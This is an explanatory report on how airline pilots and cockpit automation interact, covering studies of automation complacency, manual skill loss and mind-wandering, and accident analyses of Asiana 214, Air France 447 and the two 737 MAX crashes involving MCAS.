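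Pilots' unions have since treated the ratio more like a finding. The British union's *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety* presents it as NASA's estimate of how many times pilots keep a flight safe for each accident that pilot error helps cause, and adds that the real number is probably far higher.

Most of those flights may have been safe anyway. A crew that switches to a spare radio after the first one fails has managed a malfunction but probably hasn't prevented a crash. To count averted accidents, we would need to know how many of the 48.8 million malfunctions would have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing, and nobody has measured this.

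| Share of malfunctions that would have become accidents without the pilots | Accidents prevented in ten years | Accidents prevented for each one linked to human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

Holbrook's ratio makes more sense as a break-even point. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have become an accident without the pilots, they prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. Pilots probably pass this test easily on today's airliners, because engineers designed these aircraft assuming a crew would deal with serious failures. An aircraft built to fly without pilots would have to handle many of the same failures itself, so the ratio is weak evidence of how safe it would be.

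The calculation also uses 80% for human error, which is the top of a range of 70% to 80%. That range covers both civil and military aviation, and human error can include mistakes by people other than pilots. The 20% malfunction rate comes from a sample of audited flights, but the calculation applies it to every jet in the world. Using 70% for human error would raise the ratio to about 180,000, and halving the malfunction rate would cut it to about 79,000. These changes are small compared with the differences in the table.

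Holbrook's NASA colleague Immanuel Barshi uses the same data to get a much larger ratio, 628,865 to 1. Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, reasons that pilots intervene in some way on every flight, so he credits human abilities with all the safe flights and blames human limitations for all 388 accidents. His ratio is therefore just the number of safe flights per accident. The same calculation would credit the wings with just as many rescues, since they also worked on every safe flight.

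### What crews do on ordinary flights

Holbrook and colleagues also wanted to know what pilots do to keep ordinary flights safe. They interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers and sorted the answers under four abilities from the work of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel.

| Ability | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Anticipate | Realising early that a published arrival route will not work; comparing the time a task needs with the time available |
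| Monitor | Listening to other crews' radio calls; noticing a weight on the controls that might mean the fuel is uneven |
| Respond | Putting off a decision until more information arrives; using the autopilot to free up attention |
| Learn | Using a rule of thumb, such as passing upwind of a thunderstorm; passing on useful information to other crews |

Many of these actions come before anything has gone wrong, so a count of managed malfunctions would miss them. Few of them appear in safety records either. Pilots and controllers told the researchers that they rarely reported these actions because they saw them as part of the job.

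The researchers then looked for the same habits in flight recordings. They took 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down. They used an algorithm to identify which conditions tended to come before the excess speed, and then to find flights that had the same conditions but stayed within the limit. On one of these flights the pilot had reset the target speed in time, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent.

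Flying too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than a crash, and the crew may have caused the problem they then corrected. The method is still more informative than counting interventions, because it compares flights that were heading for the same problem but ended differently.

Recordings rarely show why a pilot did something. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4% kept fully to the route and altitudes of the published arrival. Some crews may have been avoiding storms and others may have had no good reason, but researchers would have to ask the pilots to find out.

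### Accidents that could have been worse

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined 14 accidents in which crews prevented the worst outcome. The accidents included both Qantas flights and the United DC-10 that lost its hydraulics over Iowa in 1989.

Sarter and colleagues found that the crews recognised when a checklist did not fit the situation and changed it, as the Qantas 32 crew did with the fuel transfers. When no checklist applied, they worked out a solution by trial and error. Both skills are hard to write into a procedure. The researchers expect hidden software faults and floods of alerts to require human pilots for the foreseeable future. The two Qantas flights had these problems, but most of the 14 accidents began with trouble in the engines, fuel or structure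 rather than in the automation.

The researchers chose these accidents because the crews had succeeded, so the sample cannot show how often crews succeed. Holbrook and colleagues argue for studying successful flights with a story from the Second World War, but the story is an equally good reason not to study only rescues. Analysts mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back.

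Sarter and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing five accidents, with different outcomes, in which aircraft lost power from both engines. One was TransAsia Flight 235, which crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine lost power and the captain shut down the working one.

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) also includes failures. It reviews 20 reports filed by pilots and five accidents, including both Qantas flights and the two 737 MAX crashes. Experienced crews made well-reasoned, timely decisions, while time pressure and a heavy workload appeared to make a good response harder. Pilots also struggled to know when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning a diversion. With so few cases, Chandra and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience from that of having more time, and they called their observations somewhat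 speculative.

### What a better measure would need

To measure how often pilots catch the automation's dangerous failures, researchers would have to count all of those failures, including the ones no crew noticed. For spoofing, they could compare onboard position records with radar tracks to find aircraft that strayed off course without anyone reporting it. They would also have to count the cases in which crews made a harmless fault dangerous, or the results would show only the benefits of having pilots.

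Someone would then have to establish what would have happened if the pilots had not acted. After Qantas 32, Airbus connected real A380 flight computers to a simulator and reproduced most of the failures to test how the aircraft handled. Engineers could use a similar set-up to replay a malfunction with no pilot input and see whether the automation could cope alone.

Suppose researchers replayed 1,000 malfunctions that crews had faced in service, with nobody intervening, and 20 of the replays ended in a crash. If the real crews had landed safely in 19 of those 20 cases, their catch rate would be 95%. The other 980 malfunctions would not count toward this rate, although Holbrook's method counts every one that ended safely as an intervention. With only 20 dangerous cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

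Collecting even 20 cases of one kind of failure could take decades. The fault that sent false data to Qantas 72's computers is known to have occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and it made an aircraft pitch down only once. Researchers therefore have to create most of the failures they study in simulators, as NASA and the FAA did when they compared crews of different sizes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they are likely to notice a failure sooner than a crew several hours into an uneventful flight.

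## Why is it hard for pilots to watch over a reliable machine?

The more reliable the automation is, the less often pilots see it fail and the less practice they get at taking over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. She observed that engineers who distrust people automate every task they can and leave people the ones they don't know how to automate. People then have to handle rare, hard cases without the practice they used to get from easier everyday work.

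Automation leaves pilots the work of watching it and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than people can, and faster, pilots cannot check its decisions one by one. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

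Taking over from the automation is hard because it takes time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot may have only seconds to do this when the autopilot disconnects. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the pilot needs more skill than on a normal flight. The automation may also have hidden the fault by correcting for it. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot kept the 747 under control for a while after one engine lost power, and the aircraft rolled steeply soon after the captain disconnected the autopilot.

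Bainbridge drew mostly on studies of plant operators and a few cockpit simulations. Other researchers have since measured several of the effects she described.

### Complacency

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a test of how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. In a desktop flight simulation, 24 adults each used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When the computer missed a fault, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

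The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. For some participants, the computer always caught 14 of them and left two for the person. For others, it always caught nine and left seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. After that, people with the alternating automation caught significantly more of the computer's misses, and after 40 minutes they were catching more than 80%. People with constant automation kept catching few of them. Whether their computer missed two faults or seven made no significant difference, so people could become complacent even with a poor monitor if it was consistently poor. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-automation group improved but still did worse than the other group.

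*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was, so complacency seems to depend on having other work to do. Looking less at the gauges a computer is handling is sensible, but people whose computer missed seven of 16 faults had good reason to look more often than they did.

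These participants had only brief training, and even the better automation failed 12 times an hour, while an airline pilot might go years without seeing a dangerous autopilot failure. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be a problem with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

### Loss of skill

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand without a flight director, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management system.

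The researchers counted only errors large enough to matter in service, such as being more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| **By hand, without autopilot or flight director, on arrival** | |
| Staying on course | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| **Without the flight management system** | |
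| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to break off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots missed four speeds and one altitude in 48, and the difference from hand flying was not statistically significant. Navigation was much worse. Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and climb away without an error. The others still knew how to work the radios, but they lost track of where they were or what came next on the chart. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud.

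Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, in that people keep them once they have learned them well. Thinking skills need more frequent practice. A 1971 experiment had found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about hand flying. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two results are compatible, because Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could lose a good deal of precision before failing their test.

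Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' past training. They had told the co-pilot not to volunteer help, but on a real flight an attentive co-pilot might have caught some of these errors.

### Mind-wandering

In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) used data from the same simulator sessions to measure how well the pilot monitoring pays attention. The pilot monitoring has to call out when the aircraft is approaching an assigned altitude. The 16 pilots missed 35 of 142 calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made every call.

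Pilots missed some calls because of other duties. They made 82% of the calls when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment as the call came due. They did not visibly try to schedule these other tasks around the calls.

About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the automation at its highest setting, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as pilot monitoring and 21% as pilot flying. The autopilot steered in both cases, so being responsible for the flight path may have kept pilots' minds on the flight.

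Wandering thoughts did not always cause errors. During the arrival, altitude calls came one after another. When pilots reported thinking about the flight in this phase, they had made 91% of the preceding calls, compared with 68% when they reported thinking about something else. During the approach, pilots did most of their daydreaming in the gaps between calls. Those who reported unrelated thoughts then had made a larger share of their calls, although the numbers were small.

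In an earlier experiment, reported in *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 pilots fly an arrival into New York and asked what they were thinking about. Pilots using more automation were planning ahead in 56% of their answers, compared with 29% for pilots using less, as the automation's designers had hoped. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels of automation, but they made up 21% of answers when pilots were meeting their altitude and speed targets and 7% when they were missing them. If pilots' minds wander because the flight is going well, better automation could make the problem worse.

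Neither experiment tested Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the monitoring periods averaged about 16 minutes and other tasks kept interrupting them. Pilots did no worse at the end than at the beginning. Cruise is longer and quieter. In 2009, the crew of Northwest Flight 188 overflew Minneapolis while absorbed in their laptops, and controllers could not reach them for more than an hour. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues from theories of attention that no human could sustain attention perfectly. A missed altitude call is usually harmless because the autopilot levels off anyway, so the 25% measures how often monitoring lapses, and the rate of dangerous errors is far lower.

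### Surprise

A pilot who has stopped expecting trouble must also cope with the shock when it comes. Startle is a brief reflex, such as flinching at a bang. Surprise is the mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, and it can last until they find a new explanation.

Casner and colleagues disabled the warnings for instrument faults without telling their 16 pilots, then gave them three such faults. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator showed a wrong reading while others in the cockpit stayed correct. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and only ten checked the other heading indicators. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude.

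The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong, as ice can. The usual response is to set a pitch and thrust known to give a safe speed. Fifteen of the 16 pilots instead followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Blocked speed sensors also started the emergency on Air France 447.

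No pilot in this experiment knew that a fault was coming, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from surprise. An earlier experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall, both in the usual training form and unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. They had practised carrying out the responses but had little practice at recognising when they needed them.

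### Mode confusion and Asiana 214

Even an alert pilot can experience mode confusion, believing the automation is following one rule when it is following another. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the accident partly to the crew's misunderstanding of the autothrottle.

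The pilot flying was a captain learning to fly the 777, and the pilot monitoring was his instructor. A third pilot watched from behind. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was not available. Five miles from the runway the aircraft was too high. The pilot flying wanted idle thrust and a faster descent, so he selected "flight level change", a mode that climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. But less than a minute earlier he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to break off the approach. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

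| What the pilot flying did | What controlled the speed | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Selected flight level change | The automation, which added thrust for a climb | Idle thrust and a faster descent |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | Only the pilot, because the autothrottle had switched to a mode called HOLD | The autothrottle would go back to controlling the speed |
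| Let the speed fall below the selected 137 knots | Still only the pilot | The autothrottle would add power before the speed became unsafe |

In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers wherever the pilot puts them. Boeing designed it this way so that pilots could adjust the thrust without disconnecting the system. The 777's autothrottle can also "wake up" and add power if the aircraft gets too slow, but not in HOLD. Informa Markets points out the oddity that the autothrottle would have woken up if it had been fully disconnected, but not while it was connected and in HOLD.

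The crew came close to correcting the mistake by accident. The pilot flying called for the flight directors to be turned off. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed modes and held 137 knots. But the instructor turned one back on before the other was off.

The crew had to confirm at 500 feet that the approach was stable. At that height the aircraft happened to be at the right speed and almost on the right path, but it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, with the engines at idle, so the crew should have broken off the approach. The speed then fell by about a knot a second. According to Cox, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and the instructor pushing the thrust levers forward. By then the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb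 away in time. If the wake-up feature had been available, it would have acted at about 124 knots, roughly 15 seconds before the instructor did.

The flight mode annunciator showed HOLD in green, but none of the three pilots noticed it. The pilot flying did not call out his selection of flight level change, and the instructor was probably changing the flaps at the time. William Bramble, another NTSB investigator, told a Flight Safety Foundation conference that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the pilot flying at least 24. They believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they looked elsewhere. The pilot flying had also not trimmed the aircraft and was already pulling on the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds as the speed fell were easy to miss.

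The blame extends beyond one badly informed pilot. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA test pilot who flew the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he did not understand the feature either. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and the simulator session that demonstrated the wake-up feature did not cover it. One Asiana instructor had encountered the exception in flight and warned his students about it, including this pilot, but the airline never added the warning to its manuals. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, poor communication, inadequate training in visual approaches and the crew's late decision to break off the approach.

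### What might help

Asiana told its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on down to about 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. The NTSB recommended that the airline allow more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. It concluded that with more manual practice, this pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. The FAA had already urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, and it also changed its training rules to require more.

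The better results of short-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* support this advice, but they do not prove that a few extra manual flights a month would be enough. The type of practice also matters. Casner and colleagues thought that following a flight director by hand probably does too little to maintain instrument-scanning skills, because the computer has already worked out what to do. Hand flying a programmed route also gives no practice in keeping track of position, the skill that the pilots they studied had lost most. They suggested practising this skill in flight, in regular training or on desktop simulators.

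The NTSB asked for a simpler autoflight design and an alert to warn crews of low energy near the ground. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruise. An alert has to come earlier near the ground, because the aircraft has little height to trade for speed and the engines need several seconds to build up thrust. This recommendation is based on one accident rather than a trial, but the reasoning is strong. A spoken warning could have reached pilots who were looking elsewhere, even if they would have missed a clearer mode display. Too many warnings also cause trouble, as the crew of Qantas 72 found.

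Airlines require altitude calls to keep crews attentive, but experienced pilots missed a quarter of them even with an experimenter sitting behind them. In the instrument-fault tests, pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the rest. Bramble also considered over-reliance on automation difficult to remove by training. Conversation is a simpler measure with some support. *Thoughts in Flight* cites a study in which pilots navigating with moving maps regained their awareness of position just by talking routinely about where they were and where they were going.

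Training for surprise probably has to be unpredictable. Bainbridge argued that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so instructors should teach general strategies and use failures that the trainee does not expect. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* extends the point to training, procedures and design in general, arguing that few of them would work if people could not adapt them to the situation.

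Giving pilots real work to do may help them pay attention, since their thoughts wandered half as often when they were flying as when they were monitoring. NASA's SAFEdeck design does this by having pilots start each major manoeuvre. Bainbridge had already rejected the idea of adding artificial failures, because people would stop trusting the system, although the complacency experiments might seem to support automation that fails more unpredictably.

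Another option is to hand tasks back to people at intervals. Parasuraman and colleagues tried this with a separate group of 24 young adults, who did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and then took it back. They performed about as well after the computer's turn as before it. But the researchers did not test whether taking turns helped people notice when the computer had failed.

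## How do accidents arise from the pairing itself?

Some automation failures also make it harder for pilots to correct them. Air France Flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-documented examples. In all three crashes, a false measurement affected both the computers and the cockpit displays, and the crew lost control of an aircraft whose engines and control surfaces still worked.

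### Air France Flight 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that had lain on the Atlantic seabed for almost two years. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain went to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, leaving two first officers at the controls as the aircraft, flying at 35,000 feet, approached a band of storms. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the pilot monitoring had 6,547, but the captain had not told both of them which one would act as captain in his absence.

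An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward. Air entering a tube raises the pressure inside it, and the computers calculate speed from the difference between that pressure and that of the surrounding air. The A330 has three heated probes, but ice crystals probably collected inside faster than the heaters could melt them. The pressure difference shrank, so the indicated speed fell.

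The BEA gives an example for an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8, or 80% of the speed of sound. If an ice blockage makes the reading drop to Mach 0.3, the display shows 97 knots instead of 272. The indicated altitude also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers use the speed to correct it. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
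| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; the left speed display soon falls from about 275 knots to 60 | The pilot flying takes control and pulls back |
| 2:10:10 | Stall warning sounds twice, briefly | The pilot monitoring asks what it is |
| 2:10:16 | Nose rising towards 11° | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | Left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | The pilot monitoring has asked for a descent, and the pilot flying lowers the nose partway |
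| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 2:11:42 | Aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute; stall warning stops | The captain returns |
| About 2:12:17 | Speed readings return, and so does the stall warning | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down |
| 2:14:28 | Aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16° up | |

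When the computers rejected the speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which has no automatic stall protection. A gust rolled the aircraft 8° to the right within two seconds. The pilot flying corrected the roll with large movements of the stick, but he also pulled back. He probably did so at first because he was startled, but the BEA could not establish why he continued. He may have been reacting to the false loss of altitude on his display, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

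Engineers simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs, up to about 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude barely changed. The left speed display had recovered by then. A crew would therefore probably have got through the blockage by doing little more than keeping the wings level and adding thrust. They would have needed the thrust because the automatic thrust system had locked the engines at a setting too low to maintain speed.

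The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not display this to the crew. The alert display listed consequences such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The pilot monitoring tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another data source, but the original source was about to recover, so the switch kept a false speed on the display for longer.

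The flight director may have made the climb look correct. Its bars disappeared when the computers had too few valid speeds and came back automatically when two speeds agreed, whereas the autopilot would come back on only if a pilot re-engaged it. At 2:10:26 the bars returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about as fast as the aircraft was already climbing. They disappeared and returned again shortly before the long stall warning, this time with a target of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars.

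At cruising altitude, the A330's stall warning begins only about 1.5° above the normal angle of attack. The pilot flying responded to the long warning by applying full thrust and raising the nose, which resembled the procedure he had learned for low altitude. At 37,000 feet the engines could not supply enough thrust for this to work. The computers also followed his commands by moving the horizontal tail from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. In alternate law he did not have to pull harder as the aircraft slowed, so he lacked a physical cue that conventional aircraft give before a stall.

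The stall warning then stopped although the stall was getting worse. The vanes that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so to prevent false warnings, the computers ignored them when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. But the aircraft was now falling with its wings at more than 40° to the oncoming air, and at that angle the probes measured too low a speed. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he then pulled back, which was the wrong response, and the warning stopped.

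The captain missed everything that led up to the long warning and returned about when it ended. None of the three pilots said that the aircraft was stalling. All 228 people on board died four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### The earlier losses of airspeed

Airbus had classed a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as a "major" failure, the second-mildest of the four classes. The classification relied on crews having trained in a procedure, which was to switch off the automatic systems and, if the flight was in danger, set a known pitch and thrust from memory.

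The BEA studied 13 earlier events in which A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. Four crews had not identified the problem correctly. The stall warning sounded in nine of the events, and pilots who described such events often said they had thought the warning was inconsistent with the situation. But all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits of speed and angle of attack. Their crews mostly held a normal cruise attitude or descended.

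The events therefore showed that crews could survive the failure, but not that the procedure had saved them. In December 2008, Airbus presented 17 cases of temporary pitot blockage to EASA. The following March, EASA kept the failure's classification as "major" and decided not to require airlines to fit a newer probe. Air France was already replacing its probes voluntarily, and it modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

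Seventeen safe outcomes in a row are limited evidence that such failures rarely cause crashes. If one failure in six led to a crash, 17 in a row would still end safely about 5% of the time. Crews also left some incidents out of their reports or described them too vaguely for anyone to learn much from them.

Their training had not tested the response realistically either. In the simulator, pilots knew they were about to lose their airspeed readings, and the exercise did not produce the many messages that appeared on Flight 447. They practised approaching a stall at around 10,000 feet. Neither first officer had been trained to fly by hand or follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

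The BEA concluded that other crews might also have ignored the first stall warnings, and the earlier events support this. The long pull was much less typical. The closest parallel involved a TAM A330 in 2003, which the BEA considered separately from the 13. One of its pilots pulled the stick to its stop after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded. Better training and displays might well have saved Flight 447. The earlier events cannot show how many other crews would have crashed in the same situation.

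### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack the engines and their housings tend to push the nose up. Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked.

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

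The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. A sensor stuck at a high value could make the software push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could stop this by using two cutout switches between their seats to disconnect the electric trim motor, but they then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

False data is known to have activated MCAS on three flights, and two of them crashed.

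| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° too high | About 20° too high | About 59° too high |
| Information for pilots | No mention of MCAS in the manual | No mention of MCAS in the manual | An FAA directive from November 2018 described the symptoms and what to do |
| Crew's main response | Used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Trimmed against the software more than 20 times | Used the cutout switches, then apparently turned the electric trim back on |
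| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

### The crew that saved the aircraft

The first flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, used the same aircraft that crashed the next day. During takeoff, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and it shook for the whole flight. The speeds and altitudes on the two pilots' displays differed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser began moving nose-down.

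The crew trimmed against the aircraft several times before they noticed that it was trimming by itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them.

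They had found a solution without knowing that MCAS existed, but they did not pass on everything the next crew needed. The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not about the shaking column or the stabiliser's movements. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists this incomplete entry among the reasons nobody fixed the fault. It also found that a faulty sensor had been installed on the aircraft shortly before.

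### The two crashes

The next morning's crew had the same shaking column and disagreeing displays. They asked a controller to read their altitude and speed from radar. When the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, they trimmed the nose back up, and the stabiliser moved nose-down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This stopped MCAS, but nobody had told them that the software worked only with the flaps retracted. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again.

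Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed Lion Air 610's nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. If a crew undoes only four-fifths of each movement, the aircraft will be a full movement out of trim after five. The last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the symptoms to the flight manual. The order required pilots who saw those symptoms to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew therefore had information that neither Lion Air crew had, and after the second nose-down movement they discussed the switches and used them.

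The aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the control column. The engines had stayed at takeoff thrust, and the high speed made the manual trim wheel very difficult to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim movements, so electric trim had probably been switched back on at the cutout switches. MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later, and the nose went down.

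Investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report gave MCAS alone as the probable cause, and the American and French agencies both took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023) said the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The crew's handling of speed and trim clearly mattered, but MCAS created the emergency, and the crew had to deal with a false stall warning and unreliable displays at the same time.

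*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash. According to Euronews (2019), they named design, training and maintenance among the causes, and found that Boeing had never told pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classed this as a major failure in normal flight, the same class that Airbus gave the loss of airspeed. The NTSB found that this depended on four assumptions about pilots:

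1. They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
2. They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
3. They would act immediately to reduce the force on the control column, for example by trimming.
4. They would follow any memorised procedure that applied.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The guidance said "immediate" without giving a number of seconds. An internal Boeing document, which a US House committee quoted in its 2020 investigation, put a typical reaction time at about four seconds and reported that a reaction slower than ten seconds had proved catastrophic in a simulator.

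On the Ethiopian flight, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began trimming the other way about three seconds after it ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. The Lion Air crew also began trimming after the first movement had ended, so they took about ten seconds or more. Both crews took much longer than four seconds to use the trim switches, though the pilots may have been pulling on the column before then.

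Reaction time was only part of the problem. Both crews trimmed against the movement, as the third assumption required, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they had a memorised procedure. But the movement stopped each time the crews used the trim switches, so it did not look continuous.

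Boeing had tested its assumptions by making the stabiliser move in an engineering simulator. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control forces increase and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause this in service, so the column did not shake and the displays did not show conflicting readings. The accident crews faced these signs too and had to pick out the stabiliser problem among them. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...".

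### One fault, two partners

Air France 447 and the MAX crashes each began with a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disabled or misdirected the automation and also gave the pilots false information. On Air France 447, ice disabled the autopilot and stall protection and corrupted the speed displays. On the MAX, one faulty sensor activated MCAS, shook the captain's control column and distorted the speed and altitude displayed on his side.

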